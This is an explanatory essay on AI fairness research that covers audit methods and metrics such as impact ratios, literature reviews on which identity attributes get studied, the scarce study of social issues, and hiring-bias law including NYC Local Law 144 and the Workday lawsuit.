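# Which Social Issues AI Fairness Research Covers, and Why Most Audits Focus on Identity Categories

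## What a fairness audit measures, and what counts as a social issue

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research on unjust or unequal results from automated systems, such as a hiring tool that passes over women or a face-recognition program that makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces. The encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) defines its subject as discriminatory, inaccurate or otherwise disparate results linked to a person's or group's race, gender or other attributes. Researchers therefore mostly compare identity categories, which are groups of people who share a personal characteristic. Where a law forbids discrimination based on that characteristic, it is also a protected attribute.

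Most of this work covers a few categories. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers and found that 79.9% covered gender and 30.2% covered race or ethnicity. Researchers less often test how a system handles social issues, meaning matters of public debate or collective decision such as abortion, immigration or gun policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) calls this gap a noted limitation of fairness research. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness, similarly complains that comparing groups has become a ritual that draws attention to "too narrow a set of questions".

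How narrow fairness audits are depends on what one means by narrow. An auditor can compare many groups in one situation, compare two groups in hundreds of situations, or not compare groups at all.

### An audit from start to finish

An audit is a systematic test of an AI system's behaviour, usually done by varying its inputs and comparing its outputs. The method is older than AI. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 algorithm audits, notes that government economists developed the original audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Labour economists later used the method to study hiring. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively Black or distinctively White names, and counted the callbacks.

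Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested whether large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots) discriminate by race when screening job applicants, using applicants' names to signal race. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and only their names differed. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen for one candidate at a time. They switched off the random element in the model's choice of words so that chance variation between runs would not be mistaken for discrimination.

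GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. Only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The gap is the difference between those two counts divided by the total number of pairs, (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the gap using McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with differing answers. The test statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443), or about 186. If names made no difference, a value above 6.6 would occur less than 1% of the time.

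The design is strong because the two members of each pair are identical except for the sensitive attribute. Birhane describes a standard called counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different and everything else relevant unchanged. A matched pair is a practical way to approximate that comparison. An earlier study using real people's résumés found no racial or gender bias in a few models. Those résumés also differed in education and skills, which Gao and colleagues argue made the effect of race hard to isolate.

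Of the 13 newer models in the audit, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap. A second round on gender showed a similar reversal, with most newer models favouring women. Gao and colleagues introduce their study with a lawsuit against Workday, a maker of screening software, over alleged discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Their audit covers race and gender, but both candidates in every pair are the same age, so its results can't support or weaken the older workers' claim.

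### Two ways to state a gap

Auditors usually start from a selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome. *The Rules of the City of New York* set out how to audit automated hiring tools and give the example of 100 Hispanic women applying and 40 getting an interview, a selection rate of 40%. Hispanic women are an intersectional subgroup, a group defined by two or more attributes together. Suppose that 50 of 100 White male applicants also got an interview, and that their selection rate was the highest of any group and the Hispanic women's was the lowest.

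The demographic parity difference is the distance between the highest and lowest rates:

**Demographic parity difference = highest selection rate − lowest selection rate = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10**

The impact ratio divides one group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often:

**Impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80**

Equal treatment gives a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. When treatment is unequal, the two measures can give quite different impressions. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names and about 9.7% of those with White names, a difference of about 3.2 points and an impact ratio of roughly 0.67. GPT-3.5-turbo approved about 91% of all candidates, with a gap of 2.12 points and a ratio of about 0.98. The model's gap is two thirds the size of the employers' in points, but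 much smaller in relative terms. Gao and colleagues note that the model's gap exceeds the 1.6 points that a later field experiment measured at large American firms, but it may not be larger when measured as a ratio.

The demographic parity difference also doesn't show which group a model favours, because it is never negative. Llama-3.1-8B favours Black names by 3.01 points and GPT-3.5-turbo favours White names by somewhat less, but the measure shows only the sizes of the two gaps. Gao and colleagues preserve the direction by always subtracting the Black rate from the White rate, which works for two groups but is awkward for six.

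An impact ratio of 0.80 is exactly the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" of US federal employment regulation. A ratio below it can serve as initial evidence of illegal discrimination. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, warns against using the rule as a general test. The threshold has no validity outside its legal setting, and even in that setting a court would still want a causal link between the statistic and the alleged discrimination.

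The cause of a gap is harder to identify when auditors don't use matched pairs. New York's rules allow audits on historical data, meaning records of actual applicants, who differ in many ways. Fairlearn gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Men had a higher admission rate overall, but only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, who had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Splitting the data more finely can correct a misleading overall gap like this one, but it also makes the groups smaller and adds comparisons, so some gaps will appear by chance. Audits that cover more groups therefore need larger samples or stricter statistics.

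Even if an audit finds no gap between groups, other objections to the tool can remain. Narayanan's example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that its rate of false alarms was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no disparity. People could still object to jailing anyone because a program predicts they will commit a crime, and comparing groups would not settle that objection.

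### Withheld resources and demeaning portrayals

A selection rate suits systems that hand something out. Allocative (or allocational) harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job, from members of a social group. Representational harm occurs when a system shows a group in a less favourable light than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) credits the distinction to 2017 work by Solon Barocas and others and by Kate Crawford.

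Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, describe photo-labeling systems, some of which regularly tag pictures of female doctors as "nurse". Although no doctor in the pictures loses a job over it, in their account the tag harms the standing of women as a group, and so every woman, photographed or not. This harm is harder to measure because there is no list of applicants to count. One approach is to compare the tags that a system gives to pictures of men and of women. Another is to search the output for tags or pairings that someone has already marked as offensive, though Katzman and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to think of all of them beforehand.

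Some audits measure both kinds of harm, and some papers blur the two. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 30 gave allocative harm as a motive, while only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Often the papers measured a stereotype and then cited hypothetical effects on tasks such as résumé sorting. A biased association inside a model may well lead to biased hiring, but researchers have to test hiring decisions to find out.

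### Groups, situations and issues

Every audit has a topic list, the set of attributes, situations or issues that its designers choose to test. The list's coverage is how much of the relevant range it includes. People may call an audit "broad" because it tests many attributes, many situations or many issues, but an audit that tests many of one may test few of the others.

Gao and colleagues tested one situation, the phone screen. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) was an early attempt to cover more situations. It used a language model to help generate 70 kinds of decision, including insurance decisions, and varied the age, race and gender of the person concerned. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered more of ordinary life, using 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey,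 a government record of how people spend their days. A model played characters of different races, gender identities and political ideologies who faced a choice in each setting, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The researchers found 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. Because they rewrote scenarios that showed no gap and tried again, up to three times, this count doesn't estimate how common such bias is.

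*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) lists 212 political issues rather than comparing groups of people. The issues were drawn from requests that real users had sent to chatbots, and they range from cryptocurrency regulation to the Yugoslav Wars. The paper deliberately defines an issue broadly, as any matter of public concern that is, or once was, a subject of societal debate or collective decision-making.

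| Study | Groups compared | Situations tested | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | two races, two genders | one hiring decision | none |
| *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* | by age, race and gender | 70 kinds of decision | none |
| Alexander and colleagues | six races, three gender identities, five ideologies | 268 everyday activities | none |
| Röttger and colleagues | none | one task, help with writing | 212 |

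An audit that adds more groups or situations still measures how a system treats people. The system makes a decision about someone or plays a character, and the auditor checks whether the result would differ for a different person. An audit of issues varies the topic instead. Politics can be a trait of the person or the topic itself, which is one reason the two kinds of audit are easy to confuse. In the study by Alexander and colleagues, very conservative characters tended to choose offline options, such as filling in the census on paper. This finding shows how a model portrays conservatives, but not what the same model would write if a user asked for an essay on immigration or the census.

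Röttger and colleagues combined each issue with thousands of everyday requests, such as "write a blog about", and sorted the answers on a five-point scale from "only pro" through neutral to "only con", with a separate class for refusals. If at least half of a model's answers to neutrally worded requests on an issue fall at the same point, they count that as a clear tendency. They call a consistent tendency of this sort issue bias. A model's refusal rate, the share of requests it declines, can also differ between subjects. Omission is subtler, because an "only pro" answer on capitalism may contain no false sentence and still leave out every drawback, whereas a "mostly pro" answer mentions at least one. None of these measurements requires knowing who the user is, and without groups there are no selection rates to put into either formula.

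Bandy's review makes much the same distinction in different terms. He classifies an audit as being about "discrimination" when it examines whether an algorithm treats people differently, and about "distortion" when it examines whether an algorithm presents media in a way that obscures some underlying reality, for example by favouring one party's news or suppressing certain sources. He counted 29 of the 62 audits as mainly about distortion, most of them audits of search engines, and 21 as mainly about discrimination. So the observation is weaker for audits of public algorithms in general, at least up to 2020, than for research that describes itself as being about fairness. The totals also depend on how a survey defines bias. Blodgett and colleagues included papers on social bias and excluded those on media bias, so their totals could not include studies of slanted coverage.

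Most people accept the hiring audit's target of equal treatment, a gap of zero. Issues have no such widely accepted target. Röttger and colleagues say that some issue bias is desirable, since hardly anyone wants a model to be neutral about domestic violence. Of their 212 issues, 25 concern crime or hateful ideologies. On most of the rest, people disagree about the issue itself and will probably disagree about what a fair answer looks like. An auditor can report that a model leans one way on gun policy, but needs a further standard, such as balance or agreement with public opinion, to call the lean a fault.

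*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy drawn from 172 articles and frameworks, lists five kinds of harm: allocative harm, representational harm, worse performance for some users, damage to relations between people, and damage to social systems, which includes misinformation and other harms to public knowledge. If a chatbot gives millions of readers one side of a debate, the harm fits best in the last category, even if the chatbot treats every reader alike.

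The distinction between people and subjects is not always clear. Blodgett and colleagues mention the campaign to stop using "illegal" for immigrants in everyday American speech, on the ground that the word dehumanises them. If a model writes "illegals" in an essay on border policy, the word portrays a group of people, and many readers would also see it as taking a side. An auditor looking for representational harm would record the word, while one measuring issue bias would record the essay's stance, which might be neutral.

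## Literature reviews: which groups and subjects have been studied

Several teams have reviewed fairness research and counted how many papers study each group. Gender and race lead nearly all of these counts, but the percentages look hard to reconcile. One team found that about 80% of papers study gender, and another found that only about 10% of recent papers focus on any particular group. Reviews of algorithm audits, which mostly concern search engines and social media, give a third result.

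### How often each attribute appears

Ghosh and Wilson ran a keyword search on about ten years of papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology; NeurIPS and AAAI, two large AI conferences; and FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They read the abstracts of the 727 papers they found, kept the 189 that dealt with bias or harm in AI systems, and recorded every kind of bias each paper studied.

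Gender was studied in 151 papers (79.9%), race or ethnicity in 57 (30.2%), age in 39 (20.6%), religion in 36 (19.1%) and nationality in 25 (13.2%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because many papers study more than one attribute. However, 58 papers studied only gender, one more than the number that studied race or ethnicity at all. Of those 58, 37 examined only how models link genders to occupations. Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 considered only men and women, and 114 of those acknowledged this as a limitation.

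A few papers covered people most researchers overlook. Ghosh and Wilson mention work on caste in India and among Indians abroad, on people who stutter, on speakers of lesser-known dialects of Arabic and German, and on teenagers.

Only 19 of the 727 candidates came from FAccT, one of the two main conferences on fairness. Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024) covered FAccT much more fully in *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, along with the other main conference, AIES, which focuses on AI, ethics and society. They started with all 681 papers from the two conferences between 2018 and 2022 and kept the 139 that formally defined fairness and involved a model making decisions. They counted any attribute across which researchers tried to measure or ensure fairness, whether or not a law protects it.

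The 139 papers covered 49 such attributes, most often gender, race and age. Researchers tended to divide each of these three into only a few categories. Gender was usually "female/male". The two most common divisions by race were Black and White, and African-American and everyone else. For age, researchers mostly split people into two groups, at 18 in some papers and at 25 or 65 in others.

Chien and colleagues found that 89.7% of the papers never defined these labels, and about a fifth of the studies on age didn't give the age ranges. This makes the results hard to use. If researchers report that a model treats "young" and "old" applicants alike, a 50-year-old applicant can't tell which group includes her, or whether the model would treat her like a 70-year-old.

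Researchers can also discuss unfairness without saying who it affects. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, read 526 papers from FAccT and AIES for 2018 to 2021, including the many with no formal definition of fairness, and graded how far each dealt with unequal effects on people. They found that 40% of the papers mentioned no effect on any person or group, 31% mentioned one only weakly, perhaps in passing, and 17% discussed unequal effects substantially but not as their main concern.

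Of the papers that mentioned unequal effects only weakly, 62% did not name the affected groups, while 89% of the papers mainly about unequal effects did. Race and gender were by far the most frequently named. The share of papers that did not mention effects on people fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, so attention to groups was growing quickly. The concentration on race and gender is therefore a pattern among papers that name groups, and until recently a large part of AI ethics research did not name any.

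### Why one count gives 80% and another 10%

The largest of these reviews, *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024), coded 1,570 papers from computer science and law. It found that only around 10% of the papers from 2023 focused on a specific demographic group, up from between 2% and 6% in 2017 to 2019. This seems to contradict the other reviews, because if four papers in five study gender, we would expect far more than one in ten to focus on a specific group.

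The difference comes mainly from the reviews' coding rules. Ghosh and Wilson counted every attribute a paper studied. Lenders and Oloo worked from titles and abstracts, and assigned a paper to a group only when that group was its specific focus, for example when researchers examined the history or culture behind the discrimination. Many computer scientists propose a general method for making models fairer and test it on a standard dataset, using sex or race as the attribute. Lenders and Oloo coded such papers as having no demographic focus.

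Suppose a researcher invents a new way to correct a biased prediction model. To show that it works, she runs it on the data that ProPublica collected about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and compares Black and White defendants. Her paper is about race under Ghosh and Wilson's rule but isn't about any group under Lenders and Oloo's. If every paper in the field were like hers, Ghosh and Wilson would correctly report that 100% of research covers race, and Lenders and Oloo would correctly report 0%.

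The samples also differ. Ghosh and Wilson pooled ten years of work, much of it on language, whereas the 10% figure covers a single year and includes legal scholarship. Lenders and Oloo also found only 13 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures. Even in 2023, 46% of the papers dealt with classification, which sorts people or things into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse the loan". Their totals therefore describe the older part of the field better than they describe research on chatbots.

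Researchers who test for bias mostly test for gender bias, as the 79.9% figure shows. The 10% figure shows that few researchers study in any depth how algorithms affect a particular group, even a popular one. Those who do mostly choose the group by race or gender, so the lack of in-depth studies doesn't contradict the complaint about narrow focus.

Disability is the clearest case of neglect. Lenders and Oloo found 8 papers on it in 15 years, about 0.5% of the total. They also describe research that gives reasons to doubt that general methods will work for disabled people. A job applicant with poor eyesight may run out of time on an automated test. A screening program may penalise the gap in someone's CV left by a two-year illness, and a person with a speech impairment may do badly with software that analyses video interviews. An auditor who compared "disabled" with "non-disabled" applicants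 would mix these three problems and might find none of them.

Work on intersectional subgroups, by contrast, is growing. The first two papers focused on them appeared in 2019, and 18 more appeared in 2022 and 2023.

### What the law lists and what the data contain

Counting papers shows which attributes are popular, but calling an attribute neglected also requires a standard for what researchers ought to cover. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) based their standard on the law. They compiled the attributes named in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in African, Arab, Southeast Asian, American and European human rights documents, and in American rules on fair lending and European rules on fair hiring.

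They compared this list with 36 tabular datasets that fairness researchers use to test classification methods. These datasets appeared in 142 publications up to 2021. They counted each use of a dataset in a publication as one experiment, for a total of 280. In 233 of these, they could work out or reasonably guess which attributes the researchers had treated as protected.

The table below combines the legal lists with usage counts from *Unveiling the blindspots* (2024), a short version of the study. It lists close equivalents, such as "creed" and religion, as one attribute.

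| Attribute | Legal lists that name it (of 8) | Datasets that contain it (of 36) | Experiments that use it (of 233) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 | 17 | 167 |
| Religion | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Disability or health condition | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Political opinion | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers used race in about 72% of the experiments, and sex was their other main choice. Religion, like race, is on all the legal lists, but researchers couldn't have tested for religious discrimination with these datasets because none of them records religion. Three datasets did record disability or health, but no researchers used that information.

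Political opinion is the protected attribute closest to social issues. Half of the legal lists forbid treating people worse for their political opinions, which presumably include their views on abortion or immigration. An auditor could test for this with the usual comparison between groups of people, without deciding what a fair answer on abortion is, but it was impossible with these datasets.

Researchers can overlook poverty even when their data include it. Five of the eight lists name property, wealth or something similar, and several datasets describe people's economic position. But Simson and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat wealth as something to predict or as an ordinary input. The most popular task in the field is predicting people's income.

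The zero for religion and Ghosh and Wilson's 19.1% can both be correct because the two teams reviewed different kinds of research. Researchers can test a language model for religious bias by writing "Muslim" or "Christian" into a sentence and seeing how the model completes it, but to study religious bias in loan decisions they need records of borrowers' religion. Simson and colleagues conclude that researchers have studied bias against Muslims in language models but have neglected allocative harms to Muslims, such as refused loans. So religion is neglected mostly in research on decisions about people's money and work.

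Even studies of race, the most popular attribute, often leave out or merge some racial groups. The COMPAS data include six racial categories for defendants. Of the 142 publications, 69 used these data, and Simson and colleagues could establish how 59 of them had handled race. Of those 59, 53 reduced the six categories to two, either by deleting all other defendants or by merging several groups into one. Only one publication kept all six categories, and no other kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

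The choice of attribute can also change which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues showed this with a Portuguese bank's records of telemarketing calls, which nine of the publications had used. Some researchers treated the customers' age as the protected attribute, and others chose job or marital status. They also divided age in three ways and used two versions of the data, which made seven distinct set-ups.

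The team trained 13 models under each set-up and ranked them separately by predictive performance and by how much their error rates differed between groups. They then measured how similar the rankings were across set-ups, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was about 0.75 for predictive performance and 0.04 for fairness, so models that predicted well under one set-up usually did so under others, but their fairness rankings were almost unrelated. In one run, the second-fairest model under one set-up was the second-least fair under another. A company that picks its fairest model after checking one attribute, with people grouped in one way, may get little assurance about fairness for other attributes or groupings.

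The main study covers papers only through 2021, and its list of legally protected characteristics omits some, such as veteran status, that are protected in some countries. Simson and colleagues also examined papers from 2023 and found largely the same practices, except that researchers had quickly adopted Folktables, a new family of datasets.

### Audits of search engines and platforms

Most of the research counted so far develops methods or studies models and datasets. Reviews of algorithm audits focus on systems that people use, and the balance between groups and subjects differs in these reviews.

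Distortion accounts for 47% of the audits in Bandy's sample and discrimination for 34%, but discrimination was more common at first. Up to 2016, he found seven audits of discrimination and three of distortion. From 2017 to 2020, he found 14 of discrimination and 26 of distortion. The growth came largely from audits of search engines, of which 18 were about distortion and five about discrimination.

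Many of these search audits concern politics. Bandy attributes this partly to an experiment in which a search engine's rankings led 39% more participants to say they would vote for the candidate the rankings favoured. Auditors then checked whether real search engines favour any candidate or party, and their results conflict. An early study found that Google searches for Republican candidates returned a higher share of negative articles than searches for Democrats. Another found that Google's ranking moved the average result slightly to the right, and a third found almost no difference between the parties.

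Of the 21 audits in Bandy's sample that looked for discrimination, 15 dealt with gender, race or both. The other six concerned location or differences in the prices that websites show to different customers. None had religion or disability as its main category.

Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, extended the count to the end of 2024. They screened 3,590 papers, kept 176 audits of online platforms, and classified them by Bandy's four types of problem. Distortion accounted for more than two thirds of the audits in every year since 2018. Auditors most often examined the quality of information, such as whether search results are accurate, and since 2020 they have also frequently examined harmful content.

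Only 46 of the 176 audits, or 26%, studied any group attribute. Gender appeared in 38 of them, race and age in 17 each, socio-economic situation in five, nationality in four, and religion and sexuality in three each. Urman and colleagues added each attribute to their list as they came across it in the audits. Disability isn't on the list, so apparently none of the 176 audits examined it.

About three quarters of the platform audits didn't study a group attribute, which contradicts the claim that most audits focus on identity categories, at least for online platforms. Of the 46 audits that did compare groups, 38 (83%) compared them by gender, close to the 79.9% that Ghosh and Wilson found in research on bias.

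The result is less certain beyond platforms. Urman and colleagues excluded systems that ordinary people can't interact with, such as face recognition used by the police, and discrimination is an obvious concern with many of those. Bandy included them and classified only 10 of the 22 audits from 2019 as being about distortion. Urman and colleagues attribute the differences between their counts and his to this exclusion and to their somewhat broader search.

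Chatbots are also scarce in these samples. Only 13 of the 176 audits covered generative AI, and Urman and colleagues suspect that they missed many others because people who test chatbots don't usually call the work "algorithm auditing". Ghosh and Wilson's sample is therefore probably the better guide to research on language models, and gender is the dominant category in it.

A third review, *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), uses a wider definition of auditing. It covers 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, including audits of datasets and commentary on auditing itself. It doesn't sort them into discrimination and distortion, so it doesn't show which is studied more, but it does include word counts. Some form of "bias" appears in 29.4% of the abstracts, "fairness" or "fair" in 23.1% and "discrimination" in 10.1%. Among the 263 studies with keywords, six list hate speech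 and four list misinformation.

Such counts are weak evidence that fairness was a more common theme than misinformation. The team found about a third of the studies by searching titles for six terms, including "bias" and "fairness", so these words were bound to be frequent. Also, an author who writes "bias" may mean political bias.

The same review describes auditors outside universities, who examine different issues depending on their role. The consultancy ORCAA mainly measures bias by race and gender and checks whether clients comply with regulations, and another consultancy, Eticas, looks for unfair treatment of protected groups. The Citizen Lab, a research group that the review places in civil society, investigates censorship and surveillance. Facebook's civil rights audit covered voter suppression, hate speech and racial injustice. Clients who need to show that they obey discrimination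 law will naturally pay for comparisons between protected groups.

### Whether anyone has counted social issues

An audit of distortion may not address a social issue. Auditors who check whether Google favours one party's candidates, or whether YouTube recommends false health claims, examine content rather than groups of users, but they may never examine what a system shows users about gun policy. The reviews by Bandy and by Urman and colleagues count all of this work together, along with studies of how far platforms personalise their results. Their totals therefore show that many auditors look beyond identity, but not how many study social issues.

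None of the other reviews counts social issues separately either. The most recent, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025), classified 95 studies from a search updated in September 2025. Its categories, drawn from the studies themselves, include fairness metrics, types of bias and datasets. It found that the research concentrates on fairness between groups.

One way to see the gap is to imagine a study of the essays that a chatbot writes about gun policy, and to apply each team's rules to it:

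| Review | What would happen to the gun policy study |
|---|---|
| Ghosh and Wilson | Eligible as political bias, but with no separate count |
| Chien and colleagues | Left out, unless it applied a formal definition of fairness to a decision |
| Birhane and colleagues (2022) | Included if FAccT or AIES published it, but with no code for the issue |
| Lenders and Oloo | Left out, unless it concerned discrimination against a group |
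| Simson and colleagues | Left out, because it doesn't use a table of data |
| Bandy | Counted under distortion |
| Urman and colleagues | Counted under distortion |
| Birhane and colleagues (2024) | Included as an audit, but with no code for the issue |
| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | Left out, unless its authors presented it as work on software fairness |

Ghosh and Wilson come closest to counting the papers on political slant. Their screening rule admitted papers on any slant in content and gave political bias as an example, but they reported shares only for identity categories. Since 151 of the 189 papers studied gender, at most 38, or one in five, could have studied political slant without also studying gender. The true number must be lower, because the 38 also include any papers that studied only race, religion, caste or stuttering.

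Even that ceiling applies only to papers the keyword search could find. Ghosh and Wilson acknowledge that they missed a relevant study of how image generators portray South Asia because its title didn't contain "bias", "harm" or "stereotype". The search could also have missed studies of a model's "opinions" or "stances" on public issues, and researchers have published some of that work outside the fairness conferences.

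Reviewers also tend to sort papers by the categories that the field already uses. In their review of FAccT and AIES, Birhane and colleagues read a paper on China's Social Credit System that discussed what counts as good and bad behaviour and how the system rewards it. They found it compelling work on the ethics of algorithms but struggled to fit it into the "fairness" template that most papers at the two conferences follow. They saw this as a limitation of their coding scheme.

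*A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) offers some indirect evidence of neglect. It cites a four-year analysis of FAccT which found that quantitative work on fairness was displacing discussion of AI policy and governance. The evidence is indirect because that finding is about how governments should handle AI rather than how AI systems handle abortion or immigration.

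The neglect of certain attributes is therefore much better documented than the neglect of issues. There are direct counts for disability, but the evidence for issues is mostly the opinion of people who work on them, such as Dai and colleagues. They may well be right, but confirming it would require going through a sample of fairness papers and recording whether the researchers varied the person or the topic.

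### Mostly American data

All of these counts describe research that is largely American and in English. In the FAccT and AIES papers that Chien and colleagues examined, the United States accounted for 78.0% of the authors' affiliations and 72.6% of the datasets' countries of origin. Of the 30 datasets in Simson and colleagues' collection that came from a single continent, 21 were from North America, five from Europe, two from Asia, two from South America and none from Africa.

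Platform audits are only somewhat more varied, although anyone with an internet connection can test a search engine. Urman and colleagues found that 100 of the 176 audits included data from the United States, and Germany came second with 24. English was used in 132 audits, Mandarin Chinese in five, and Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers, in none.

Of the 17 platform audits that examined race, 11 looked only at the United States, and the categories were mostly ones Americans would recognise, such as White, Black, Asian and Hispanic. Simson and colleagues note that the US government classifies people from the Middle East and North Africa as White. An auditor who uses those categories can't detect discrimination against this group, or against Muslims if the data doesn't record religion. Auditors in Europe may be unable to examine race because datasets there rarely record it.

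Findings about political content in one country may not apply in others either. Urman and colleagues give the example of a social media algorithm that ranks right-leaning posts above left-leaning ones in the United States. The same algorithm might behave differently in a European country with many parties, or under an authoritarian government, because it would have different posts to rank.

Lenders and Oloo found that research from and about poorer countries has grown in recent years, and they describe a case that shows why it is useful. When Covid-19 stopped students from sitting A-levels, the British school-leaving exams that are also taken in Bangladesh, an algorithm predicted their grades. It relied on mock exams, which Bangladeshi schools don't normally hold, so students there had to sit unfamiliar, hastily arranged tests. It also relied on each school's past results or, where a school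 had no digital records, on an international average that was often lower than the school's real results. An auditor who compared British students by gender and race would not have found these problems.

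## Laws, datasets and researchers' own accounts: why identity categories dominate

Law, data, method and habit could each push researchers towards gender and race. Discrimination law makes employers compare these groups. Organisations often record people's sex, sometimes their race, and seldom their religion. Changing "he" to "she" in a test sentence is easy, and researchers tend to reuse datasets from earlier papers. All four factors probably contribute, but each would produce a somewhat different pattern of coverage, so the counts in literature reviews can help to separate their effects.

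### The four-fifths rule

Under US employment law, an employer can discriminate without meaning to. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral, such as a strength test, screens out one group much more than another and the employer can't justify it. Disparate impact can be proven without showing intent, but it requires comparing groups, so American employers were counting applicants by race and sex decades before they used AI.

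Federal agencies set out a standard comparison in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Suppose 300 men and 200 women take a screening test, and 120 men and 60 women pass. The pass rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. This is below the 0.80 threshold, so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. The employer would then have to show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the women could win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally useful test that fails fewer women.

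The guidelines allow for small samples. If only ten women had taken the test and three had passed, the ratio would again be 0.75, but one more pass would raise it to 1.

The rule covers race, sex and ethnic groups. The guidelines expressly do not cover discrimination by age or disability. Other federal laws forbid both, but the guidelines don't require employers to count their older or disabled applicants.

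### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 of 2021 applied the same calculation to AI used in hiring. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor must be independent. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, this rules out anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor takes records of past applicants, or test data if there are too few records, and sorts the people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor then calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each category, and the employer publishes the ratios. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the selection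 rate is the share of the category that scored above the median.

The city took its categories from a form that large American employers must send each year to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Employers report their headcount by sex and by seven categories of race and ethnicity, which combine into 14 intersectional subgroups. The form doesn't cover age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, so audits under Local Law 144 don't have to report them, although the city's human rights law protects all four.

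Audits can also omit people in the categories that the law covers. An auditor may exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as the law firm Seyfarth notes, so a group of 39 in a pool of 2,000 applicants could be left out of the ratios. The employer must state how many applicants the auditor excluded because their race or sex was unknown, but that number doesn't show how the tool treated them.

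Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool without violating that law. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published ratio could help someone sue.

Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

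Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but they have little force without enforcement. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one violation. The auditors checked the same companies and identified 17 possible violations. So few reports have been published that the law can't be the direct source of many audits. It may have more influence as an example, because researchers cite it when they explain why fairness testing matters.

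### *Mobley v. Workday*

The lawsuit against Workday, which makes screening software, includes claims that a Local Law 144 audit would not test. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says that employers using Workday's tools rejected him more than 100 times. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that some rejections came within hours and that the plaintiffs suspect no human read the applications. The judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the case proceed on disparate impact.

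If an employer in New York had this software audited, the auditor would compare applicants by race and sex, which is relevant to part of the case. But a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still select equal shares of men and women and of every racial group, so that every published impact ratio would be 1.

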